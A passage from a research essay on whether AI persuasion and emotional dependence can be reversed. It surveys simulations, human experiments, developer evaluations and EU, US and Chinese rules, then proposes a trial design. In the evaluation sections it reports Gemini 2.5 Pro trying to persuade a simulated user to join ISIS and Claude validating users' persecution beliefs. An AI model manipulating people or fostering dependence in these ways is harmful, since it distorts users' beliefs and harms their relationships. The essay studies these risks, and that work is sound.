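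The researchers also simulated 100 agents using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. The agents received no new evidence, and the researchers never removed the authority.

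Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over one year. The researchers removed about 98,000 repetitive conversations, then measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

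When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why variety fell. An update can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. Because a new version replaced each old one, the data can't show whether variety would recover without the AI.

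### Do simulated groups behave like human ones?

Language models seem to conform more than people do. *DEBATE* (2025) compares real four-person discussions with versions in which language models played the participants. In a sample of 20 groups that human annotators labelled, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents gave over 80% of the weight, on average, to the views of others and the rest to their own starting opinions.

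Memory accounts for some of this. *DEBATE* reports that agents running on GPT-4o mini converged about twice as much when their initial opinions and first posts were removed from their memory. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had no memory, so they were probably much easier to tip, and to keep tipped, than agents that could recall their earlier views.

People also get information from outside any one group. Anna hears about the high street from shopkeepers and local newspapers as well as from Ben, which weakens his influence on her. She can also suggest a compromise, such as closing the street at weekends, whereas the agents had to choose one of two opinions.

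But people's memories and their lives outside the group don't always make them easier to change back. Someone who has defended a view in front of friends may be reluctant to drop it, and people can choose friends who agree with them. The simulations show that a group can stay changed after an AI leaves and which conditions make this likely, but not how often it would happen among people, because nobody knows how strongly the majority influences people in a real group of friends or colleagues.

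### What happens in human groups

The clearest human evidence of an AI's influence outlasting its presence comes from *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 1,155 people to play a puzzle in which they collected points by moving through a network. The best strategy, which people rarely discovered for themselves, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five successive generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the best strategy. All later players were human, and each learned by watching a player from the previous generation.

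The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines. In the other 6, people learned it but later generations lost it. Only 1 of the 15 all-human populations ever found it. The populations that had started with machines were ahead by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by about 229 points three generations later, so 57% of the advantage remained. (The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 407.)

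This strategy had advantages that most opinions lack. It earned more points, and players could see one another's scores before choosing whom to learn from, so 87% of them picked the highest scorer. People kept the strategy because it worked, but a false belief about immigration has no such score. The experiment also replaced the people in every generation, so it shows that people can pass on what a machine taught them, but it doesn't test whether Ben can stop Anna from changing her mind back.

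Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*) studied how groups settle on a convention when there is no right answer. Groups of 24 players repeatedly described the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners and saw how similar their descriptions were. When 3 of the 24 were AI agents, the group agreed more closely than an all-human group did, and the agents tended to adapt to the people. When 8 or 12 were agents, agreement fell, and people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. With 18 agents, agreement was strong again, but the group described the shape in terms of triangles and squares, while human-led groups had described it as a sitting rabbit.

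People were less willing to copy partners they took for AI, except in groups where agents were the large majority. But people in those groups agreed less with the final description. Chen and colleagues suggest that they were conforming to what had become normal without being persuaded that it was better. If so, the six people might soon return to the rabbit once the agents left. Or they might keep using the triangles because each expects the others to do so. The researchers never withdrew the agents, so the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

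An AI can also affect whom people listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,265 people rated political statements, read other people's responses and chose whom to follow. Some participants also saw responses from a bot that gave them accurate information in a style suited to them. These participants' beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points in the control group.

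They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, even when the bot was excluded from the comparison. Those new contacts could help preserve the change after the bot leaves, as followed accounts may do on X. But everyone in the treatment group had a bot, so they may have followed better-informed people partly because more were available. The bot stayed until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new contacts would have preserved the change without it.

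### Does the influence reach people who never used the AI?

There seems to be very little evidence on whether views that people pick up from an AI spread to friends or group members who were not exposed to it. Existing experiments cover parts of this process.

A conversation with a chatbot can change how someone talks to the next person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss economic growth and the environment with a chatbot, then with a human. People whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the human, compared with 31% for people whose chatbot had always disagreed. The human was a research assistant following a script, so the study couldn't measure whether the participants changed anyone's mind.

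Seeing someone else accept an argument can also persuade people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people changed their attitudes more when another participant in the conversation accepted the argument first than when that participant resisted it. Anna might influence Ben this way, although the other participant in the experiment was also an AI.

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on untreated people. They gave awards to Reddit users from accounts that looked either human or automated, then tracked how others responded to the recipients' next posts. Awards from bots did not detectably improve those responses. When an apparently human account praised a recipient's morals, the recipient's later posts received more votes, but this result disappears under stricter tests that account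 for the number of comparisons. The awards came with a one-line message and were not meant to change anyone's opinion, so the study provides little evidence about the spread of persuasion.

Effects on friends would also be hard to detect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert chatbot moved its users by 0.034 SD. If each user passed on a fifth of that to a friend, the friend would move by about 0.007 SD, and a study would need more than 300,000 friends in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The single overt conversation in the same trial had an effect of 0.36 SD. A fifth of that is about 0.07 SD, which a study could detect with about 3,000 friends in each group, as long as the researchers randomised whole friendships so that treated people didn't influence the control group.

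## Do current evaluations and rules ask whether influence can be reversed?

Current evaluations and rules mostly don't ask whether influence can be reversed. The tests that developers run before releasing a model end when the conversation does, or involve no people at all. Researchers have followed people for months afterwards in separate studies, but release decisions don't depend on those studies. Rules in Europe and China mention irreversible damage and emotional dependence, but they don't require anyone to check whether users recover after they stop using the AI.

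### Google's tests on people

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks it tests for, alongside others such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each risk, Google defines a "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory. The definition doesn't specify how long the changes must last.

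Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied an earlier version of this framework. Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Some discussed an issue with a chatbot that had been instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google recorded people's opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures the chatbot changed people more than the flashcards did, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the new model had not reached the critical level.

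Akbulut and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a foundation for how it tests its models. It covered finance and health as well as public policy. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their decision. In the health studies, people chose between two invented food supplements. The chatbot was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that results on one subject don't predict results on the others.

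At the end of the study, every participant watched a video explaining the deception, read about it and had to pass a quiz. Participants last rated their opinions before this debriefing, so the results don't show whether it reversed the change in their opinions. One more rating afterwards would have shown how much of the change it undid that day.

Google's security policy also depends on whether people and institutions can respond to manipulation. The company recommends less protection against theft for a manipulative model than for one that could greatly speed up AI research. Google reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. It recommends stronger security for the research model partly because the effects of a theft could be long-lasting.

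Manipulation may leave more time to respond, as Google says, but harm that builds up slowly can still be hard to undo. Neither of these tests measured whether social defences would undo such harm.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for. Kowal, Timm and colleagues describe several of its tests in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). In one, people judged how persuasive written arguments were. In MakeMePay, one model tried to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a particular word.

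In April 2025, OpenAI left persuasion out of the categories tracked under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. The framework's criteria for tracking a risk include that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, so whether people recover from AI persuasion bears directly on whether OpenAI should track it.

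In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. In these tests, another model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. This could catch a reply that encourages someone to drop their friends, but people can become attached to a chatbot that never says such things. In the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, distress at the end of conversations rose even among people talking to the cold versions.

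Anthropic has also studied how persuasive people find written arguments and, more recently, how people ordinarily use its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that people might be losing control of their beliefs or decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this, though the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Claude sometimes validated a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

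People chose to have these conversations, a strength that persuasion experiments usually lack. The proportion with such potential rose over time, and users rated those conversations more highly, so a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to reveal the problem. But Sharma and colleagues didn't measure whether this potential led to actual consequences. If somebody sends a break-up message that Claude wrote, the transcript doesn't show whether the couple later gets back together.

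### Testing whether a model will try

If a model refuses to manipulate people, there is no influence to reverse. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test whether models refuse. It contains 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for terrorism. One model is told to argue for a statement, and a second plays a user who starts out strongly opposed, with a belief of 20 or less out of 100. A third model judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join ISIS.

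The software can also track the simulated user's belief, but Kowal and colleagues left that out of their results. They argue that an attempt to persuade matters even when it fails, because the same message might work on somebody more vulnerable. It would also be unethical to test whether the persuasion works by trying to recruit real people into ISIS. Several of the same researchers worked on the experiments by Costello and colleagues, which measured people's beliefs and corrected them afterwards. The benchmark can identify which models need such a test, but it can't measure how long their influence would last.

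In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues cover many more kinds of behaviour. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and another model scored the replies on measures related to learning, emotional support, relationships and other parts of life. Models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations. This is useful evidence about the models, but simulated users can't show whether real people neglect their friends or later recover their habits.

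### Where the follow-ups come from

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the largest of these programmes with human participants. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), it reports dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years. One of them, Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with expert persuaders, has the longest follow-up of chatbot persuasion described above.

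AISI released that study in June 2026 (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The follow-up came three months later. A developer could likewise add a follow-up to a finished test, as long as it can still contact the participants and hasn't corrected them.

The table compares these evaluations. The last column covers any later survey, removal of the AI or correction.

| Evaluation | Who or what it tests | Outcome | When | Follow-up, removal or correction |
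|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro release test (Google) | 610 people | Opinions, donations, petitions | Right after the chat | None reported |
| Harmful manipulation studies (Akbulut and colleagues) | 10,101 people | Beliefs and choices | Right after the chat | Debriefing, but no later rating |
| Emotional reliance test (OpenAI) | Model's replies | Breaches of policy | During the chat | None |
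| Disempowerment study (Sharma and colleagues) | 1.5 million real conversations | Potential for disempowerment | During the chat | None reported |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval (Kowal and colleagues) | Model talking to a simulated user | Whether it tries to persuade | During the chat | None |
| ImpactBench (Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) | Ten models talking to simulated users | Helpful and harmful behaviour | During the chat | None reported |
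| Comparison with expert persuaders (AISI) | People | Policy attitudes, donations | Right after the chat and months later | Follow-up after 5–10 months |
| Conspiracy experiments (Costello and colleagues) | 3,996 people | Belief in a conspiracy theory | After persuasion and after correction | Correction, but no later survey |

None of these takes an AI away from its regular users. The experiments that do, such as the two-week break from ChatGPT, are separate research projects.

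### European rules

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques, but only if these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban treat a harm's duration and reversibility as relevant to whether it is significant. Reversibility can therefore affect whether a system is illegal, but the ban doesn't require developers to run follow-up studies.

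Evidence of significant harm is also hard to get from experiments. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure milder outcomes because researchers can't ethically cause people serious harm to see how long it lasts. Courts and regulators may have to rely on evidence from ordinary users, but isolating the AI's effect is much harder outside an experiment.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must list risks that could be systemic, considering factors such as how quickly a risk could materialise, how far it could spread and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

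The factors aren't needed to get harmful manipulation onto the list of risks to assess, because it is one of four that every developer who signs the safety chapter must assess anyway. They matter more for risks that the code doesn't name. A developer worried about people losing contact with their friends, for instance, could cite the difficulty of restoring those friendships as a reason to assess that risk. Even then, the developer can judge reversibility without measuring anything.

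### Rules for companion chatbots

New York and California passed the first American state laws aimed at AI companions. Both require companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law also requires reminders, at least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human. California's requires similar reminders for users known to be children, along with a suggestion to take a break. These measures could reduce use, but neither law requires companies to find out whether users are becoming dependent or how they cope after they stop using the product.

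Xin (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "embedding values and procedural defence") that the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide. China's approach treats such relationships as part of a person's wider social life, which the state should protect. An article in Just Security urges the United States to move towards China's approach and treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages.

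China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address dependence much more directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships, or design a service to replace real social contact. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI and tell them how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use.

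Some of the Chinese rules cover how a user's relationship with a chatbot ends. Users must be able to leave easily, and the chatbot can't keep the conversation going to stop them. Companies must let users copy their chat history and, where possible, announce in advance that a service is closing. In the shutdowns that Do and colleagues studied, users often lacked advance notice and a way to save their conversations.

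But the rules don't require companies to measure whether people recover. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers matters such as how long people use the service, their ages and how the company responds to emergencies. Latham & Watkins's list of these matters doesn't include how users are doing after they leave, or whether they see their friends again. A regulator could therefore learn that people use a companion for fewer hours without knowing whether the damage to their relationships has been repaired.

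The ban on virtual partners and virtual family members for minors makes this gap more serious, because any child who already had such a companion has to lose it. The ban may well be the right policy, but it removes companions nationwide. A survey of these children would show how losing a companion affects a group that the existing experiments leave out.

The rules also exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, if they don't offer continuing emotional interaction. Yet most people who became less lonely during the two-week break from ChatGPT had been using it mainly for productivity. Rules about companions won't cover an assistant whose usefulness displaces human contact.

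### The case for short tests

Release tests have to finish before the model is released. Google assesses a model's critical capabilities before first making it available outside the company, and may run lighter tests on later versions. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google tested several versions during development. If it had to wait ten months after each test, the results would describe versions it had long since replaced.

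Short tests are also much cheaper for the same precision. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points, on a scale where people's answers have an SD of 30. A study needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. If only 14% of the effect remains months later, the study has to detect 1.4 points, and it needs about 7,200 people in each group. The required number rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.14², or about 51, before allowing for people who drop out. (Adjusting for people's initial views reduces both numbers.)

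There is also an ethical reason to keep tests short, because measuring how long a false belief lasts means leaving some participants with it, at least for a while. Researchers can protect participants by correcting everyone right away, but then they can't observe how the belief would have faded without correction.

A chatbot's immediate effect on users is evidence about its lasting effect. If it can't change anyone's mind during a conversation designed to persuade, a large effect a month later is unlikely. A short test can therefore work as a first screen, provided the developer remembers that small effects might add up over many conversations. It also works well for comparing two versions of a model, unless there is reason to think that one version's effects last longer.

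### How short tests can rank risks wrongly

That last condition may not hold. Two models, A and B, could each shift people's opinions by 10 points in a single conversation. If 10% of A's effect and 60% of B's remained after a month, A's users would still be shifted by 1 point and B's by 6. A test that ends with the conversation would score the models as equally risky.

Repeated use would widen the gap. If people had one such conversation a month, and each had the same effect, the total shift just after each conversation would approach 11 points for A and 25 for B. A third model, C, might shift people by 14 points, with only 10% of that left after a month. C would rank as the most dangerous of the three on the short test, although its lasting effect would be 1.4 points, less than a quarter of B's.

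There is little evidence on whether real models differ this much. The large differences in retention found so far come from studies that also differed in their topics and methods. For now, the objection to short tests is stronger when they are used to compare topics than when they are used to compare models. Akbulut and colleagues found the largest immediate effects in finance, but AI influence may do more lasting damage in other areas. People might forget a chatbot's investment advice within a week but keep a belief about their health for years.

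Short tests also miss differences in how well corrections work. One model might mislead people with invented documents and another with true facts taken out of context. Both might shift beliefs by 10 points, but the shift caused by invented documents may be easier to correct.

Finally, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that testing a single arranged conversation can exaggerate the danger. Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't shown up in the world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

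A developer that relies on short tests could focus too much on dramatic shifts that disappear within a week and neglect smaller ones that last. It can't tell which shifts last without following up with at least some of the participants.

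## How should a test of reversibility be designed?

A developer can learn how much of a chatbot's influence remains by following up with its test participants, but not what would remove it. Testing that requires researchers to assign people at random twice, first to create the influence and then to try different ways of undoing it. None of the chatbot studies described so far assigns people at random at both stages, but medicine and psychology already have most of the methods needed.

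### Designs from medicine and psychology

A randomized withdrawal trial tests whether a long-term drug is still working. Patients take the drug for a set time, and researchers then randomly assign them to continue or to switch to a placebo. In *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Human Drugs* (2019), the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes a trial with 55 people who had taken sodium oxybate for 7 to 44 months to prevent cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. The median change in the number of attacks over two weeks was an increase of 21 among those who switched to a placebo and zero among those who continued.

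That trial showed that the drug was still having an effect. It couldn't show whether the people who stopped ended up as they would have been if they had never taken it, because everyone in the trial had taken it. A test of reversibility therefore also needs a group that never uses the AI.

Psychologists use a similar method, the reversal design, in which they measure a behaviour, introduce a treatment and then withdraw it. Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff (2013), in *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, describe a study of four teenagers with type 1 diabetes who could earn vouchers for testing their blood glucose. The teenagers averaged 1.7 tests a day before the vouchers, 5.7 while they could earn them and 3.1 afterwards. The drop suggests that the vouchers worked, but 1.4 of the 4 extra daily tests (35%) remained. This lasting increase could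 be habit or chance, because the study had only four people and no control group.

Dallery and colleagues list the reversal design as "Not applicable if behavior is irreversible". If a behaviour stays changed after the treatment ends, the design cannot show that the treatment caused the change. Because a test of reversibility may find that a behaviour stays changed, it needs a control group to show that the AI caused the change.

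Researchers already compare sequences of treatments by randomly assigning participants twice, a design described in *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects*. The second assignment often depends on how well someone has responded, but it doesn't have to. *Experimental Manipulations to Test Theory-Driven Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* gives the example of a trial for mothers and children with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers started with either medication or behavioural training, and eight weeks later a second random assignment decided whether they would add the other.

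### One protocol, step by step

Suppose a chatbot helps people with everyday tasks but also argues for a four-day working week, and recommends accounts and online groups that support the idea. Researchers could test whether its influence is reversible as follows:

1. For four weeks, before anyone has the chatbot, participants answer weekly surveys and name five friends they see regularly.
2. Researchers randomly assign a third of the participants to a never-exposed group, which doesn't get the chatbot at any point. The rest get it.
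3. For eight weeks, the exposed participants use the chatbot and talk to it about work at least once a week.
4. Everyone answers a survey. Researchers then randomly assign the exposed participants to continue, to stop, to stop and receive a correction, or to stop and receive help restoring their contacts.
5. Everyone answers further surveys on the same dates, one week, one month, three months and six months later.

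For the correction, participants talk to a different chatbot, which has their transcripts and supplies counter-arguments and missing context. Help with contacts covers unfollowing the accounts the first chatbot recommended and arranging to see the friends named at the start. It includes no arguments about the working week.

The month of surveys at the beginning lets people who dislike surveys leave before anyone is assigned to a group. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 4,423 people enrolled, but the researchers randomised only those who had stayed active during the first four weeks. In each group, 81% completed the final survey.

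The second assignment should include everyone who had the chatbot, even people it didn't persuade. Withdrawal trials in medicine usually keep only patients who responded to the drug. In *Continuing efficacy of milnacipran following long-term treatment in fibromyalgia*, for example, only 151 of 340 patients qualified. A trial that kept only people with high support for a four-day week would include some who happened to score high that day. Their scores would fall by the next survey anyway, which would look like reversal. *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials* (Lehert, 2026) examined 36 trials and found no significant effect of such selection on the difference between drug and placebo, since both groups consist of selected patients. The never-exposed group has not been selected this way, so comparing it with a selected group would be unfair.

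Researchers should also wait until week eight to make the second random draw. *Sustained remission following the discontinuation of tofacitinib in patients with rheumatoid arthritis* reports a trial in which the researchers decided at random, before treatment began, who would stop which drug. They acknowledge that the groups could have differed by the time people stopped, and they also list the lack of a group that continued both drugs as a limitation.

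The protocol allows researchers to compare the groups' average support for a four-day week one month after the second assignment. In an invented example, the never-exposed group scores 50, those who continue 60, those who just stop 56, those who get a correction 52, and those who get help with contacts 53.

| Comparison | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Continue minus never-exposed | 10 points | Effect of the chatbot while people use it |
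| Stop minus never-exposed | 6 points | Residual effect after removal |
| Stop against continue | 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 | Reversal fraction of removal |
| Correction against stop | 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67 | What a correction undoes beyond removal |
| Help with contacts against stop | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 | What restoring contacts undoes beyond removal |

If the exposed participants had been 9 points above the never-exposed group at week eight, retention after removal would be 6/9, or 67%.

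The result for contacts would be evidence of lock-in, since nobody in that group heard a new argument. But they also got attention from the researchers and pleasant evenings out. To control for this, researchers could give the people who just stop the same amount of help with something unrelated, such as sorting their photographs.

The correction needs a similar check, because counter-arguments also weaken support that the chatbot didn't create. Researchers could give the same counter-arguments to some of the never-exposed group. If that group's support fell from 50 to 47, the corrected participants, at 52, would still be 5 points above it, so the correction would have undone only 1 of the chatbot's 6 points, a reversal fraction of about 0.17. This fraction measures how much of the chatbot's own effect has gone, whereas the 0.67 measures how close people came to the support they would have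 had with neither the chatbot nor the correction.

Stopping can itself also affect people. In guidance on control groups, the FDA warns that withdrawing a drug can make a patient worse even if the drug was no longer helping, so the drug wrongly appears to have been working. It suggests reducing the dose slowly. People who miss a chatbot may also feel worse at first, so researchers could reduce access over two weeks and survey people again months later.

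### What to measure

| Outcome | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Several questions on the topic, and open questions that people might answer using the chatbot's claims |
| Confidence | How sure people are of each answer, from 0 to 100 |
| Behaviour | Real choices, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus |
| Accounts followed | Public lists of followed accounts, with the participant's permission |
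| Time with named friends | Days on which people saw or called each friend they named at the start |
| Reliance on the AI | Records of use on every device, and whom or what people ask first when they need help |
| Views of untreated contacts | Surveys of two friends per participant who don't get the chatbot |

Asking about named friends matters because total social contact can recover while a particular friendship doesn't. Zhao and colleagues asked how many people participants had interacted with and for how long, so their measure would count a chat with a new colleague the same as a reunion with an old friend.

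Participants should invite their two friends before the first assignment, because someone the chatbot has already persuaded might invite people who already agree. Researchers should also expect gaps in the data on followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues obtained lists of these accounts for fewer than half of their participants.

With seven outcomes and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30% if the outcomes are independent (1 − 0.95⁷). Researchers therefore need to name one main outcome in advance or set a stricter standard for all seven.

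### When to randomise whole groups

Randomly assigning individuals works well unless they influence one another, in which case some of the AI's influence reaches the control group. Suppose a chatbot moves its users by 10 points, and they move colleagues in the control group by 2. The researchers would see a difference of 8. After the chatbot has gone, the users might be 4 points above where they would have been and their colleagues still 2, leaving a difference of 2. The researchers would conclude that 25% of the chatbot's effect on its users remained, when 40% did.

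Researchers can solve this problem by assigning whole workplaces, classes or circles of friends. In some workplaces nobody gets the chatbot, and in others a random half of the staff do. Comparing the staff without the chatbot in the two kinds of workplace shows how far the influence spreads. At the second assignment, they could withdraw the chatbot from all its users in some workplaces and from half of them in others. If opinions return to normal only where everyone has stopped, colleagues who still use the chatbot are probably sustaining the change in the other workplaces.

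This design needs more people, because colleagues tend to resemble one another and each adds less new information. The required number increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people per workplace and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between workplaces. With 20 people per workplace and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs nearly twice as many people. Assigning whole groups is worth that cost when the question is about spread or group opinion, or when participants know one another. For strangers recruited online, assigning individuals is usually enough.

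### Raising the dose and lowering it again

A trial that switches a chatbot on and off can show that some influence remains, but it can't trace a hysteresis loop. To look for one, researchers could vary the dose, meaning the number of conversations per week in which the chatbot argues its case. One group would spend three weeks at each dose in the sequence 0, 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 0. A comparison group would stay at 0 for 15 weeks, then move to 1 when the first group returns to 1.

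By week 18, both groups have had one such conversation a week for three weeks and have seen the same news, so only their histories differ. If support is 57 in the group coming down and 52 in the group going up, the same dose has given two different results.

That 5-point gap could still be a lag, so other participants should follow the same schedule with six or nine weeks at each dose. A gap that stays at 5 points instead of shrinking to 1 is much better evidence of hysteresis. Another group given the same facts in a leaflet would show how much of the gap comes from information alone.

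Each phase needs several surveys to show whether opinions have settled. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* cites guidelines that require at least three measurements per phase, and recommend five, for experiments on individuals.

A simpler version varies the dose only when reducing it. In an example the FDA gives, researchers randomly assigned people taking 20 mg of the antidepressant fluoxetine every day to continue, switch to 70 mg once a week or switch to a placebo. Both fluoxetine groups had fewer recurrences of depression than the placebo group. A similar test of a chatbot would show how much continued use is enough to sustain its influence, but not whether the same amount of use could have created it.

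### How many people?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. For an immediate effect of 0.36 SD, like that of the single overt conversation about basic income, n is about 121. If only 14% of that effect remains, or 0.05 SD, n is about 6,280.

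Surveying people before the trial reduces this number considerably. If their earlier answers have a correlation of r with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers removes a share r² of the variation and multiplies n by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, n is multiplied by 0.36 and falls from 6,280 to about 2,260. In a smaller example from Lehert, a trial that needs 50 people per group when background measures explain 21% of the variation needs only 26 when they explain 59%.

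A correlation of 0.8 is realistic over two months. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's attitude to basic income, among other things. This cut the standard error of their final comparison from about 0.04 SD to 0.018 SD, as would be expected with a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.9. Over six months the correlation will probably be lower. At 0.6, n would be about 4,020.

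The protocol makes the never-exposed group twice as large as each of the others because several comparisons use it. Detecting a residual effect of 0.05 SD with r = 0.8 requires about 3,390 people in that group and about 1,700 in each of the four exposed groups. That makes roughly 10,200 people at the last survey, or 12,600 at the start if 81% stay. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At that rate, recruiting 12,600 people would take about 20 million emails. A company with millions of users could recruit them far more easily than a university could.

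Even this trial would be too small to measure how well a late correction works. If a correction undid three-quarters of a 0.05 SD residual effect, the difference would be 0.0375 SD, which takes about 4,020 people per group to detect, even with r = 0.8. The same correction given straight after exposure, when the effect is 0.36 SD, would make a difference of 0.27 SD, which 215 people per group would be enough to detect without any adjustment. Researchers with limited money could therefore test corrections early and use their largest groups to test whether the change lasts.

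### Has the influence gone, or was the study too small?

Suppose researchers run the trial with 121 people per group, enough to detect the immediate effect, and survey them again later, when the true remaining effect is 0.05 SD. They have only about a 7% chance of finding it statistically significant, so they will very likely report "no significant effect". But if they estimate the effect at 0.05 SD, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.30 SD, so the influence could have vanished or more than 80% of it could remain.

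Researchers often misread non-significant results as "no effect". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. An equivalence test is better because it checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Researchers choose bounds, such as −0.1 and 0.1 SD, then run one test of whether the effect is above the lower bound and another of whether it is below the upper one. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between the bounds.

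Combined with the ordinary test, this gives four possible conclusions, shown here for bounds of ±0.1 SD:

| 90% confidence interval for the residual effect (SD) | Differs from zero? | Within the bounds? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.06 | No | Yes | Any remaining influence is negligible |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes | Some influence remains, but too little to matter |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Yes | No | Influence remains and may matter |
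| −0.15 to 0.25 | No | No | Nobody can tell yet |

According to Lakens, an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.1 SD needs 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within those bounds, if the true effect is zero. His formula gives about 6,850 per group for bounds of ±0.05 SD, or about 2,470 after adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome. If a true effect of 0.02 SD remains, the ±0.05 SD bounds require about 13,700 per group without that adjustment.

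An equivalence test can also support the opposite conclusion, that removing the AI had almost no effect. This test compares people who stop using the AI with people who continue. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the equivalence bounds, stopping made no difference large enough to matter.

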